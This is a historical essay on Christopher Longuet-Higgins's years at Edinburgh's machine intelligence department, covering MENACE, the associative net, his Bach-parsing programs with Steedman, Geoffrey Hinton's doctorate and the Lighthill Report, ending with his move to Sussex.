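# Christopher Longuet-Higgins, the Edinburgh machine intelligence department and the move to Sussex

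## How three scientists came to share a department at Edinburgh, 1963–1967

Christopher Longuet-Higgins (1923–2004) was a British theoretical chemist who gave up a Cambridge chair in 1967 to study the human mind using computers. He moved to the University of Edinburgh, where he founded the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception with Donald Michie, a biologist and former codebreaker, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist. Edinburgh was then one of very few places in the world doing research on artificial intelligence (AI). The department did not last. Gregory left in 1970, and Longuet-Higgins and Michie disagreed about the purpose of AI research. In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the public body funding most of the work, published the Lighthill Report, a survey of AI so critical that British funding for the field dried up. Longuet-Higgins largely agreed with the report.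 He moved to the University of Sussex in 1974 and worked there on vision and music until he retired in 1988.

The three founders were all born in 1923, and none of them came from a computing department. Each had turned to computers to pursue a question from another field.

### Michie's group at Hope Park Square

Michie's question dated from the war, when he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the mathematician Max Newman's group. Outside working hours he talked about machine intelligence with Alan Turing. Michie's belief that people could build machines able to think and learn went back to Bletchley, according to Howe (2007) in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. Jim Howe took over Gregory's laboratory in 1970, so he wrote as an insider. After the war Michie went into experimental biology, and by 1963 he was Reader in Surgical Science at Edinburgh,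 a post one step below professor.

Michie had no digital computer, so he built a learning machine out of matchboxes, which he described in a 1963 paper. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, had one matchbox for each position it could face. Each box held beads, with a different colour for each possible move. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made that move. After a win or a draw, the operator added beads of the colours drawn in that game, and after a loss, removed the drawn beads. Good moves became more likely over many games, and the machine learned to play well. Williams, Galanos and Yang, in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, count MENACE as a very early case of reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by reward and penalty. Michie wanted to build machines that learn, so it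 didn't matter to him whether people learn the game in the same way.

In 1963 Michie also set up a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. The university recognised it in January 1965 as the Experimental Programming Unit, with Michie as Director. *AI in the UK* (Wheeler and Michie, 2001) dates the first Machine Intelligence workshop and a new postgraduate diploma to 1965 as well. The workshops brought researchers together and led to a series of books, and Michie called the diploma the first AI graduate course in the world. His colleagues Rod Burstall and Robin Popplestone later designed POP-2, a programming language that British AI researchers relied on for years.

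According to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, Edinburgh created a Computer Unit under Sidney Michaelson in 1963 and split it into a Department of Computer Science and a regional computing centre in 1966. Michie's unit developed alongside these but belonged to neither. By the time the Cambridge scientists were looking for a new base, Michie had a staff, a title and a research programme. Howe describes his chief interest as finding the design principles of intelligent robots.

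### A psychologist, a chemist and a plan for a brain institute

Gregory, who studied perception and liked building apparatus, described his Cambridge laboratory with obvious regret in *Trying to set up a brain unit and moving to Edinburgh*, an interview recorded in 2006. The laboratory took up the whole top floor of a new wing and had a soundproofed chamber, a dark room and its own workshop. He also used an old telescope at the university observatory, where he and the engineer Stephen Salter worked on taking sharp photographs through a turbulent atmosphere. The American Air Force paid for that project because better pictures of the moon would help in choosing a landing site.

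According to the History of Modern Biomedicine Research Group's *Professor Richard Gregory*, Gregory's scientific turning point was his earlier study of a man, blind from birth, who gained his sight at the age of 52. Observing what the man could and could not make sense of by sight led Gregory to think that sight was closely tied to touch. By the mid-1960s he was impatient with physiologists, who in his view knew a good deal about the retina but were "not getting into the brain". He thought a computer that could see would offer a way in, and would also let him explore philosophical questions about perception through technology, by building answers and testing them. In 1964 he had been a visiting professor at MIT, one of the American centres of the new subject.

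Longuet-Higgins came from a more distant field, chemistry. As an undergraduate at Oxford he had published a landmark paper on the structure of diborane, a molecule that puzzled chemists. From 1954 he held the chair of theoretical chemistry at Cambridge, where he built up what was arguably the best department of its kind in the world. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 1958. According to *H.C. Longuet-Higgins (1923-2004)* (2004), an obituary notice from Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), he had done all the chemistry he wanted to do by the age of 40. He had also studied for a music degree at Oxford alongside his chemistry, and from 1962 he was publishing on music.

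According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, which holds Longuet-Higgins's papers, Longuet-Higgins turned his attention during the 1960s to how people's brains store and retrieve information, and he regarded computers as useful tools for studying such processes logically. Computers are useful to a theorist of memory because writing a program that stores and recalls something requires specifying exactly what is stored, in what form, and how it is retrieved.

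Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, both fellows of Corpus Christi College, tried to start a brain research institute at Cambridge. According to Gregory, the attempt failed because the university was already launching two new subjects, one of them ethology (the study of animal behaviour), and would not take on a third.

So they tried Sussex, a new university on the edge of Brighton that had received its charter in 1961. Gregory said that this attempt "didn't work for various reasons", but did not give the reasons. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland was proposing an institute of brain and behaviour at Sussex in the same period. His proposals are in the Zuckerman Archive's *CSA. Correspondence with Dr N.S. Sutherland*, a file of 1963–1965 from the papers of Solly Zuckerman, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser. The University of Sussex's *Notes on the provision of a building to house an Institute*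 (1964) cover the case for such an institute, its research and the building it would need. The archive's catalogue does not connect Gregory or Longuet-Higgins with these papers. Sutherland's scheme may have attracted them to Sussex, or it may have left no room for a second one, but both are guesses. Longuet-Higgins did move to Sussex ten years later, where he was attached to experimental psychology.

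### Edinburgh finds the money

Accounts differ on who brought Gregory and Longuet-Higgins to Edinburgh. Howe says Michie took the initiative and had persuaded both men to join forces with him by October 1966. Bushell says the two were looking for a university that would support their work and settled on Edinburgh after encouraging talks with Michie. Gregory credited Michael Swann, who "set us up in Edinburgh", and mentioned Michie as someone who was "already there". These accounts are broadly compatible. Michie could offer colleagues and an operation that was already running, but only the head of the university could offer a department. Swann, a biologist who had become Principal in 1965, was willing to offer them one.

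British universities were expanding fast after the Robbins Report of 1963 called for many more student places, and a principal who wanted a new department could hope to get one. Edinburgh had just created one for computer science. The Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception was unusual in having no undergraduates to teach. It was funded by research money, mostly from a large SRC grant that Michie, Gregory and Longuet-Higgins held jointly. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, also contributed.

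Michie had written a survey of computing research in British universities for the SRC, *Computing Science in 1964*, which the council published in 1965. The council had therefore already taken his advice on the field, which may have helped the grant through, though it is impossible to say. The SRC also paid for Longuet-Higgins himself. The University of Edinburgh's obituary, *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, records that he gave up the Cambridge chair for an SRC senior research fellowship, which he exchanged a year later for a Royal Society Research Professorship. Neither was an ordinary university chair, and he could eventually take the second with him when he left Edinburgh.

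Sources disagree about when the department began, mostly because they count from different events. The university created it in October 1966, and Michie became its director that year. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins moved from Cambridge in 1967, which is why obituaries and biographical notes often give 1967 as the founding date. The University of Edinburgh's *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence* lists them as heads of their sections from 1967. In his 2001 recollections with Wheeler, Michie mistakenly dated their move to 1968 and the start of his own unit to the mid-1950s, in what he called a "top-of-the-head list".

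Longuet-Higgins can fairly be called a co-founder of the department, but he did not found AI at Edinburgh. Michie had already been working there for three years, and Bushell describes Longuet-Higgins as one of the scientists drawn to a newly established team. He had agreed to come before the department existed, and he was one of three holders of the grant that paid for it. He ran one of its three sections from the day he arrived, on terms that left him free to pursue his own work. Without the Cambridge pair, Edinburgh would still have had an Experimental Programming Unit, but probably not a department with "Perception" in its name.

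### Three sections and one robot

The department had a separate section for each founder's interests. Michie's Experimental Programming Unit joined intact and kept its name. Gregory called his section the Bionics Research Laboratory, bionics being the study of living systems for engineering purposes. Longuet-Higgins called his the Theoretical Section. Michie later counted Bernard Meltzer as a fourth partner. Meltzer's Metamathematics Unit worked on getting computers to prove theorems, but it remained outside the department until the reorganisation that followed Gregory's departure.

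The common project was a robot. Gregory recalled that the Church of Scotland had offered them a large deconsecrated church as a laboratory, but withdrew the offer because it disliked the idea of a robot walking up the aisle. The building plans went to waste, and Gregory and Longuet-Higgins arrived to find no laboratory. Swann gave them an army building instead and promised to have the soldiers out in six months. Nearly forty years later, Gregory joked that they were still there. He told the story for laughs, but it indicates that the robot was among the department's earliest plans.

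Gregory remembered wanting an intelligent machine that could see, on which they could try out their ideas. The division of labour followed from what each section had to offer. Gregory's group knew about eyes and could build hardware. Williams and colleagues list Salter, Gregory's engineer from the telescope project, among the robot's builders. Michie's unit had the programmers to write software that would control the machine and let it learn. Longuet-Higgins's natural share was the theory of memory and language, which a robot would need if people were to talk to it. The robot's full name suggests that somebody had conversation in mind. Freddy was short for FREDERICK, which Williams expands as "Friendly Robot for Education, Discussion and Entertainment", with the last four letters standing for information retrieval and the collation of knowledge. The name is half a joke, but discussion and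 information retrieval are much closer to Longuet-Higgins's interests than to Freddy's eventual job of assembling wooden toys from a heap of parts.

Wheeler and Michie credit the assembly robot to a collaboration between two of the three sections, Bionics and the Experimental Programming Unit, and do not list Longuet-Higgins among its builders. His group worked on memory, language and music, none of which required a robot arm.

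The founders' different aims for computers were visible on paper before the department existed. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, describes a diagram in Michie's survey for the SRC, in which Michie drew the field as a dumbbell. One bell stood for advanced computer science and automation, the other for computer-based research on the central nervous system. The bar between them was a bridge, or "channel of communication", which Michie marked with a question mark. He put machine intelligence in the first bell and computational psychology in the second, each close to the bridge. Two years later, his department included people from both sides.

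A program that learns to recognise a cup by a method no brain could use would be a success for a robot engineer. Someone who wants to know how people recognise cups would learn very little from it, except perhaps that the task can be done in more than one way. But Michie did not think of himself as merely an engineer. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) gave the scientific goal of AI as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found", which would include those in the cup program. Longuet-Higgins wrote in the same year that the main justification for AI was the light it could throw on human thought. Both men had been arguing for years by then, so these statements may be sharper than anything either would have said in 1966, but the diagram is early evidence that they already disagreed.

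Howe goes further and says that serious disagreement about the nature and aims of AI marred the collaboration "from the outset". Williams makes the same judgement in almost the same words, but he drew on Howe's history, so his account is not independent evidence.

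## What Longuet-Higgins's Edinburgh group built, 1967–1973

Longuet-Higgins's section at Edinburgh began by studying memory. He worked with David Willshaw, a doctoral student, and Peter Buneman. Willshaw later dated this work to 1967–1972. By 1972 the section had become the Theoretical Psychology Unit.

### From the hologram to the associative net

In the 1960s some scientists suspected that the brain stores memories the way a hologram stores pictures. To make a hologram, an experimenter shines two beams of laser light on a photographic plate, one of them scattered by an object. The plate records the beams' interference pattern. Shining either beam on the developed plate regenerates the other, and one plate can record many pairs of beams. Every part of the plate holds some information about the whole object, which appealed to theorists of memory because memories seemed to survive local damage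 to the brain.

Longuet-Higgins had proposed a device of this kind himself in 1968. His "holophone" did for sounds what the hologram does for light. It had a bank of filters, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies and followed by an amplifier. Recording a signal turned up each amplifier in proportion to the energy passing through its filter. Given part of the signal, the device produced the continuation, but with a great deal of noise. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins simulated it in POP-2, using a random signal of 801 components. A cue of 400 components recalled the rest with noise about twice as strong as the signal, and storing more signals made the recall worse.

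Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, replaced the hologram with a simpler model of associative memory. They objected to the hologram as a theory of the brain because nobody had explained how the brain could split incoming signals into their frequencies accurately enough, or how it could clean up the hologram's noisy recall. Willshaw's thesis under Longuet-Higgins, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), reprints the paper and its sequels.

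Their first replacement used cards with pinholes. If one card has two holes and another has three, light passing through both on to a screen makes six bright spots, one for each pair of holes. If those spots are made into pinholes in a third card, and light is shone back through it and the three-hole card, 18 rays come out. Six of them meet in threes at the positions of the original two holes, while the other 12 scatter. A detector that ignores anything fainter than three rays therefore recovers the two-hole pattern exactly. This threshold removes the noise, which neither the hologram nor the holophone could do.

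Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, pointed out a difficulty in building this device from nerve cells. Many different pairs of points share the same spot on the third card, so a single spot can stand for pairs that never occurred together. The group responded by giving every pair its own switch, and the result was the associative net.

The net is a grid of input lines running across and output lines running up, with an on/off switch at each crossing. Every switch is off at first. To store a pair of patterns, the operator sends pulses along the chosen input and output lines at the same time, which turns on every switch where two pulses cross. Switches that are already on stay on. To recall an output pattern, the operator sends pulses along the chosen input lines alone. An output line fires if the number of pulses reaching it through switches that are on meets a threshold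 equal to the number of active input lines.

For example, take a small net and store inputs {1,2} with outputs {3,5}. This turns on four switches, joining input 1 to outputs 3 and 5 and input 2 to the same two outputs. Then store {2,4} with {1,6}, which turns on four more. Now send pulses along inputs 1 and 2, with the threshold at 2. Outputs 3 and 5 each receive two pulses and fire. Outputs 1 and 6 receive one pulse each, through input 2, and stay silent. The recall is perfect. Storing a third pair, {1,5} with {2,6}, spoils it:

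| Pulses received when the cue is {1,2} | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two stored pairs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After three stored pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Output 6 now fires as well, because input 2 reaches it through a switch from the second pair and input 1 through a switch from the third. The net does not record that those two switches were turned on on different occasions. In a 1970 review the group stated the general limitation that if two input patterns both fire an output line, any third pattern made up entirely of lines from those two must also fire it. The worked example in the 1969 paper has the same flaw. It stores four pairs of three-line patterns in an eight-by-eight net, turning on half of the 64 switches. Three of the cues give perfect recall, and the fourth also fires one extra output line.

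Errors of this kind limit how much the net can store. Suppose there are *N* input lines and *N* output lines, each pattern uses *M* of them, and a fraction *p* of the *N*² switches is on. An output line that should stay silent fires only if all *M* of its switches on the active input lines are on, which has probability *p^M*. With about *N* such lines, errors start to appear when *N* × *p^M* reaches 1. If half the switches are on, that happens when *M* = log₂*N*, so each pattern should use very few of the lines. Storing *R* random pairs leaves a given switch off with probability exp(−*RM*²/*N*²), and setting this to one half gives *RM*² = *N*² × ln 2. Each recalled pattern carries about *M* × log₂*N* bits, which is *M*² bits here. The net therefore stores *N*² × ln 2 bits, or about 0.69 bits per switch, which is the most it can store at any value of *p*. An ordinary computer memory of the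 same size stores one bit per switch but cannot associate anything.

The 69 per cent is a limit for very large nets. For a net with a million lines each way and patterns of 20 pulses, Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated 0.54 bits per switch, enough to store about 1.7 billion pairs. For recall to stay accurate after half of the "on" switches fail at random, the patterns need 84 pulses and the threshold must be lower, which reduces capacity to 39 million pairs. The same figures apply if the switches are intact but half the cue is missing.

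It is harder to judge how much the net reveals about the brain. Its lines and switches have obvious counterparts in nerve fibres and synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and the psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested in 1949 that a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. David Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum also had much the same structure as the net, and it predicted which synapses should change with learning. But Pieter van Heerden, who had developed the holographic theory, objected in *Nature* in January 1970 that the net could not recognise an image that had moved, changed size or become slightly distorted. The group replied that his model couldn't account for human flexibility either. They had already granted that perhaps nothing in the brain matched their network exactly, but they defended the principle and the arithmetic.

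### Rules for hearing Bach

Mark Steedman joined the group in 1969 with a psychology degree from Sussex. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2014) lists a 1973 doctorate under Longuet-Higgins on the formal description of musical perception. *On Interpreting Bach* (1971), by Longuet-Higgins and Steedman, starts from the task of writing down a melody that someone plays on a keyboard with no expression. One black key serves for both G sharp and A flat, and the lengths of the notes do not directly show where the bar lines fall. A trained musician usually gets both the note names and the bar lines right on a first hearing. As far as the two men knew, no theorist had set out the rules for doing so.

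They wrote one program for metre, which used only the lengths of the notes, and another for key, which used only their positions on the keyboard. Both relied on what they called the rule of congruence. Under this rule, every note should fit the key or metre until the composer has established it, unless the note would fit no possible key or metre. The reason is that a listener can recognise an exception only after learning what is normal.

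The metre program takes the length of the first note as its initial unit of time. It can then group units into larger ones, but it never returns to a shorter unit or adopts one that cuts across the current beat. A note that starts on the beat and lasts two or three units is evidence for a larger unit, and so is what the authors called a dactyl, a note followed by two equal shorter notes and then a longer one. In the C minor fugue of Book I, the first note gives a sixteenth-note unit, the third note doubles it, and a dactyl starting on the fifth note doubles it again to a quarter-note. The spacing of the accents then gives a half-note unit, which is half of Bach's bar. A quarter-note later in the melody starts off the beat and on its own would suggest bar lines in the wrong places, but the program keeps the beat it has already established.

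The key program begins with all 24 major and minor keys and eliminates those that do not contain the notes it receives, with an allowance for the way composers alter scales in minor keys. The subject (the opening melody) of the C sharp minor fugue in Book I begins C sharp, B sharp, E, D sharp. After three notes only F minor and C sharp minor remain, and the D sharp rules out F minor. If a note eliminates every remaining key, or if several keys remain at the end, the program prefers a key whose keynote is the first note of the melody, and failing that, a key in which the first note is the fifth of the scale. Further rules determine how to write notes outside the key, mostly by keeping them harmonically close to earlier notes.

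Longuet-Higgins and Steedman tested their programs on the 48 fugue subjects of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. The key program found the right key for all 48 and wrote every accidental as Bach did. The metre program made mistakes in six fugues, and in many others it found the smaller metrical units but not the full bar. It could not infer a metre for the six subjects whose notes were all the same length. Longuet-Higgins and Steedman thought a musician would probably make three of the six mistakes too, because in those fugues Bach departs from the beat before he has made it clear. A fourth mistake came from ignoring pitch, and a fifth from treating short rests as part of the metre when they only marked phrasing.

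The authors worked out their rules on the same 48 melodies, so the perfect score for key shows only that a short set of rules can describe the collection. They left open whether the rules would work on other music. They already knew that the program would choose the wrong key for the second Kyrie of the B minor Mass, where the second note breaks the rule of congruence. Longuet-Higgins did not deal with the uneven timing of live performance until he wrote a later program at Sussex.

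The paper appeared in one of the *Machine Intelligence* volumes that came out of Michie's workshops, and its authors half apologised for putting it there. Their programs only expressed their own provisional views on how an educated musician makes sense of a melody, and discovered no rules for themselves. Michie had built MENACE to learn, but these two members of his department were offering a theory of what people do when they listen, in the form of a program that did not learn.

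### Language and the School of Epistemics

Longuet-Higgins and Steedman called their music programs "parsing" programs, a term from linguistics, and language was the group's other main subject. Anthony Davey, whom Longuet-Higgins supervised with Stephen Isard, wrote a program that played noughts and crosses against its operator and then described the game in English. According to Williams and colleagues, the main problem was explaining the strategic significance of each move. A good commentator doesn't just list the squares played, but points out that one move threatened a line and the next blocked it, and leaves out what the listener can work out alone. To do this, a program has to choose its words using its record and analysis of the game. Noughts and crosses is so simple that nearly all the difficulty lay in the English, which made it suitable for this work. Davey's book on the program,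 *Discourse Production*, came out in 1978.

An earlier project was a computer-assisted typewriter, which Bushell describes as a very rudimentary form of predictive text. Predicting what a typist will write next requires recall from a partial cue, as did the holophone's task of continuing a signal, though the two may have worked differently. The department also tried simple question-and-answer exchanges with computers. Longuet-Higgins's papers include a "conversation piece" between him and a machine called Fred.

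Memory, music and language were studied in different university departments, and in 1969 Longuet-Higgins helped to found the School of Epistemics to bring together people interested in the mind. He defined epistemics as "the construction of formal models of the processes", whether perceptual, intellectual or linguistic, "by which knowledge and understanding are achieved and communicated". This definition covered all of his group's work. Four years later he proposed the name "cognitive science" for much the same field.

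Williams and colleagues name Longuet-Higgins alone as the school's founder. The University of Edinburgh's *Angus McIntosh (1914-2005)*, an obituary by the linguist Heinz Giegerich, calls McIntosh its co-founder and the "prime mover" in its creation. McIntosh was the professor of English language and, like Michie, had served at Bletchley Park, where he began to see what computers could do for the study of language. Obituaries tend to be generous with credit, but a school that reached across the university would have needed support from outside Longuet-Higgins's department. The school continued after Longuet-Higgins left Edinburgh. Barry Richards, a philosopher, became its director in 1974, and it became the Centre for Cognitive Science in 1985.

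Longuet-Higgins also discussed the mind before a wider audience in the early 1970s, when he shared Edinburgh's Gifford Lectures with the philosophers Anthony Kenny and John Lucas and the biologist C. H. Waddington.

### Geoffrey Hinton's doctorate

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, arrived in 1972 as Longuet-Higgins's doctoral student. The group's work on neural networks as memories had interested him. He planned to build a system called LUDWIG (Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar), starting by getting neural networks to learn.

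By then his supervisor was losing faith in them. Hinton told Galanos (2024), in an interview for an Edinburgh oral history, that Terry Winograd's MIT thesis had helped convert Longuet-Higgins to symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. Winograd's program carried out English instructions about coloured blocks in a simulated world. Hinton also attributed the change to temperament, saying that Longuet-Higgins liked things neat and disliked probabilities. The group's earlier work fits that description, with switches that are either on or off and keys that are either possible or eliminated. But the change was probably less sudden than Hinton remembers, because the group wrote the Bach programs, which were already symbolic, while it was still working on the associative net.

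Hinton remembered most of their meetings as shouting matches. Longuet-Higgins listened, understood what Hinton was doing and told him it was the wrong approach. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if he had no results in six months, and six months later he would ask for another six. Nearly everyone else at Edinburgh, with Willshaw among the few exceptions, agreed with Longuet-Higgins. They cited a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not perform some simple tasks. Hinton answered that the proof did not apply to networks with more layers, though nobody yet had a good way of training those.

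Another objection was that neural networks could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself and then resumes where it left off. By 1973 Hinton had a network that could do this. It drew capital letters from instructions, and he defined an I as a T with a stroke across the bottom, so the network had to interrupt the I, draw a T and then return to add the stroke. To resume, it used a short-term associative memory that recovered the interrupted state from a part of it. This was close to the work that had drawn Hinton to Edinburgh, but when he described the network in his first talk to the research group, they were baffled that anyone would bother, since POP-2 could already do recursion.

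Isard became in effect a second adviser, and Hinton got on with him much better. Hinton thought the student Longuet-Higgins really wanted was Richard Power, a good programmer who worked on language with symbolic methods. Power wrote a program in which two simulated robots talk to each other to achieve a shared goal.

Hinton's thesis, *Relaxation and Its Role in Vision* (1977), was about how a visual system can choose the best consistent interpretation of a picture when each part has several plausible ones. His test program received a set of overlapping transparent rectangles and had to find a puppet in them. A rectangle might be an upper arm or a thigh, and an overlap might be a joint. The program gave each hypothesis a value between 0 and 1 and turned logical relations into numerical limits. For instance, two hypotheses that could not both be true could not both have values near 1. The program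 then repeatedly adjusted all the values together, a process called relaxation, until those in the best consistent set were close to 1 and the rest were close to 0.

The method was in effect a compromise. Much like a neural network, it adjusted many graded values in parallel, but the hypotheses were explicit symbols, Hinton wrote the constraints between them by hand, and the puppet program did not learn. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast recorded after the Nobel Prize, Hinton told Mitchell that Longuet-Higgins spent five years trying to talk him out of neural networks and never succeeded. Hinton's convictions did not change, but his thesis conceded more than the remark suggests.

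These are Hinton's memories, half a century old, of an argument he went on to win. He believes he survived as a student only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society. Around 1975, after the group had moved to Sussex, Hinton solved a programming problem in Longuet-Higgins's music research. Longuet-Higgins replied, "How come you can do this and you can't do anything else?", then immediately apologised. Hinton also remembers his advice that "reading rots the mind", which suited Hinton and meant that a researcher should try to solve a problem before looking up how others had solved it. Hinton told Mitchell that Longuet-Higgins was very helpful in the end, and in his thesis, written when the arguments were recent, he thanks him for having "tirelessly supervised the work".

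## The quarrel at Edinburgh, the Lighthill Report and his resignation, 1969–1974

In 1969, while Longuet-Higgins was helping to found the School of Epistemics, Michie and Howe were starting Conversational Software Ltd to sell POP-2. Howe thinks it was probably the first company in the world to come out of AI research. The historian James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that Michie had "a rather swashbuckling style" of directing large team projects, with goals that could lead to industrial uses. Longuet-Higgins worked with a few students and colleagues on questions with no commercial use, such as how people remember patterns or hear the beat in a melody.

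The two groups also had to share equipment, and Bushell names competition for access to computers as one cause of the growing friction. Michie wanted a new machine, the American PDP-10, so that he could run the software of AI researchers in the United States, most of whom used one. It was expensive, and he wanted the SRC to pay for it.

### Gregory leaves and the department becomes a school

Gregory had chaired the department and handled much of its routine business. He resigned in 1970 and went to Bristol, where he had money from the Medical Research Council to set up a Brain and Perception Laboratory. According to Bushell, the question of who should take over the administration caused further friction.

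The university responded by turning the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, run by a Steering Committee, and gave each research group departmental status. Michie's Experimental Programming Unit became the Department of Machine Intelligence. Gregory's old laboratory kept its name under Howe, and Meltzer's unit joined the school as the Department of Computational Logic. Longuet-Higgins's Theoretical Section became the Theoretical Psychology Unit, a change that Howe recalls disgusted some local psychologists.

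The new structure gave the founders more distance from each other, but Howe judged that it did not reduce the tension. According to Bushell, the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a new department, independent of the one he had helped to found.

### Why Brian Flowers called in Lighthill

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the whole field of AI. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair at Cambridge and had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, but he had never worked on AI. He finished the survey in July 1972, and the SRC published it in April 1973 with four commentaries. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the resulting symposium, also contains Longuet-Higgins's fullest statement of what he thought AI was for.

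Lighthill said the SRC commissioned the report because it was receiving more and more applications for AI research, from several disciplines, and its chairman wanted an outsider's view of the field. He described the report as a lay person's personal view after two months of reading and discussion. Agar found Lighthill's expenses claim, for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

Howe says the SRC called in Lighthill because it had heard about the discord at Edinburgh. Bushell puts more weight on money, saying the council was worried that British AI was not delivering what its researchers had promised, while both Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers. Agar argues that the SRC guided Lighthill before he began, so the survey was less independent than it looked. He also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.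 Fleck describes resentment at Edinburgh, where other departments with heavy teaching loads disliked the publicity that AI attracted and the freedom of its staff to concentrate on research.

Michie thought the procedure itself was improper. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990), he points out that the SRC already had a policy review from its own Computing Science Committee, which had earmarked machine intelligence for more support. He says the council had endorsed and published this review before Flowers privately commissioned a rival. The dates contradict this. The review came out in June 1972, but Agar cites a letter from Flowers to Lighthill of September 1971, and Lighthill was writing to Michie by February 1972. Michie also says that Flowers had read the review in draft, which fits the letters better.

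These explanations can all be partly true. An expensive request from a department whose professors were known to be quarrelling would have worried any funding body. The published survey does not mention the quarrel, but that is weak evidence against Howe, because Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before publication. He could have heard about the quarrel from A. H. Cook, to whom he wrote two days after writing to Michie. Cook was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge, and Agar suggests that he could therefore speak very frankly.

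### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating documents or assembling products. Category C used computers to build theories of the central nervous system and of psychological processes such as memory and language. Category B was the "bridge" between them, and its basic activity was building robots. Lighthill used "robot" loosely, to cover programs that played chess or talked about coloured blocks as well as machines with cameras and arms.

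Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken this map, directly or indirectly, from Michie's dumbbell diagram of 1964. Michie had put a question mark on the bridge, and Lighthill in effect concluded that the bridge failed to connect the two sides.

Lighthill was moderately favourable to category A, but he compared it with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same years. The authorities had accepted that an automatic landing system built with conventional control technology would fail less than once in ten million landings. Speech recognition worked only with tiny vocabularies, and machine translation had produced very little for enormous sums of money. The programs that succeeded contained extensive, detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the possible structures of a chemical compound from measurements of its fragments.

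Category C had also disappointed the people who entered it with high hopes, but Lighthill thought it had changed psychology for the better, because building a computer model showed which theories could not be made to work. He saw some value in speculative work on neural networks for associative recall, a description that fits the associative net. He warned theorists doing this work against "the besetting applied-mathematics sin" of not mastering the experimental facts. He had consulted Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw, Buneman and Isard.

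Lighthill's harshest criticism was of category B, and his main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among *n* alternatives at each of *r* steps faces *n^r* possible paths. With ten alternatives, six steps give a million paths and twelve give a million million, so faster computers soon stop helping. Programmers could narrow the search with heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first, but Lighthill objected that people had to supply these. The best chess programs of 1972 played at the level of a good county club player, which he credited to the human skill in their rules for evaluating positions. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever". He expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with category A joining engineering and category C joining psychology and neurobiology.

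Lighthill also suggested, half seriously, that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, the Sussex psychologist, replied in the first commentary that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

Sutherland wanted the letter B to stand for "basic". He thought this research had its own aim of finding the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour and the principles behind them, whether or not any animal used them or any factory needed them. Robots were useful because a machine that takes its input straight from the world exposes problems that people otherwise solve for it without noticing. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and they studied how to use heuristics against it as part of their subject. Sutherland defended the field but not Edinburgh. He thought much British work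 was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that Edinburgh's postgraduate course put too much emphasis on conventional mathematics and logic.

Roger Needham, of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, basically agreed with Lighthill. He argued that many of the programming ideas Sutherland credited to basic AI had come from elsewhere, and that "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities.

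### What Longuet-Higgins wrote

Longuet-Higgins began by praising Lighthill for asking whether each piece of AI research had a technological or a scientific purpose. Anyone proposing a technological project should have to state its aims, cost and likelihood of success, as with any other development work in automation. He said there was no need to repeat Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology or his doubts about robotics as a technological enterprise.

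He then criticised the SRC's own policy review. A panel of computer specialists had classed several subjects as machine intelligence because none seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. They included computational logic, the analysis of real scenes and the use of a robot as an analytical tool. Longuet-Higgins doubted that the first two would make much progress without such study. He also asked why, if machine intelligence was whatever did not involve human thought, analytical chemistry should be left out. He named no colleagues, but Meltzer ran a Department of Computational Logic, and Michie had the robot.

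His stated disagreement with Lighthill was about how to study the mind. Lighthill seemed to attach more importance to the brain's hardware than to its software. Longuet-Higgins accepted that anyone modelling the brain's networks had to respect its anatomy, since it would be foolish for an engineer to guess at a computer's circuits when he could open it up and look. But to explain what the computer was doing, the engineer would also need to understand the logic of its programs and the meaning of the languages they were written in. Psychologists asked the equivalent questions about people, though Longuet-Higgins thought their theories were seldom sophisticated enough for the subject. Linguistics was the exception, and he thought it perhaps no coincidence that AI's most impressive achievement so far was a program that understood language (almost certainly Winograd's).

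Longuet-Higgins predicted that for some time the most valuable AI research would express abstract theories of mental abilities as programs, and that mathematical models of the brain would matter less. This was quite a change for him, as he had co-invented the associative net, and it matches Hinton's memory of their arguments in the same period.

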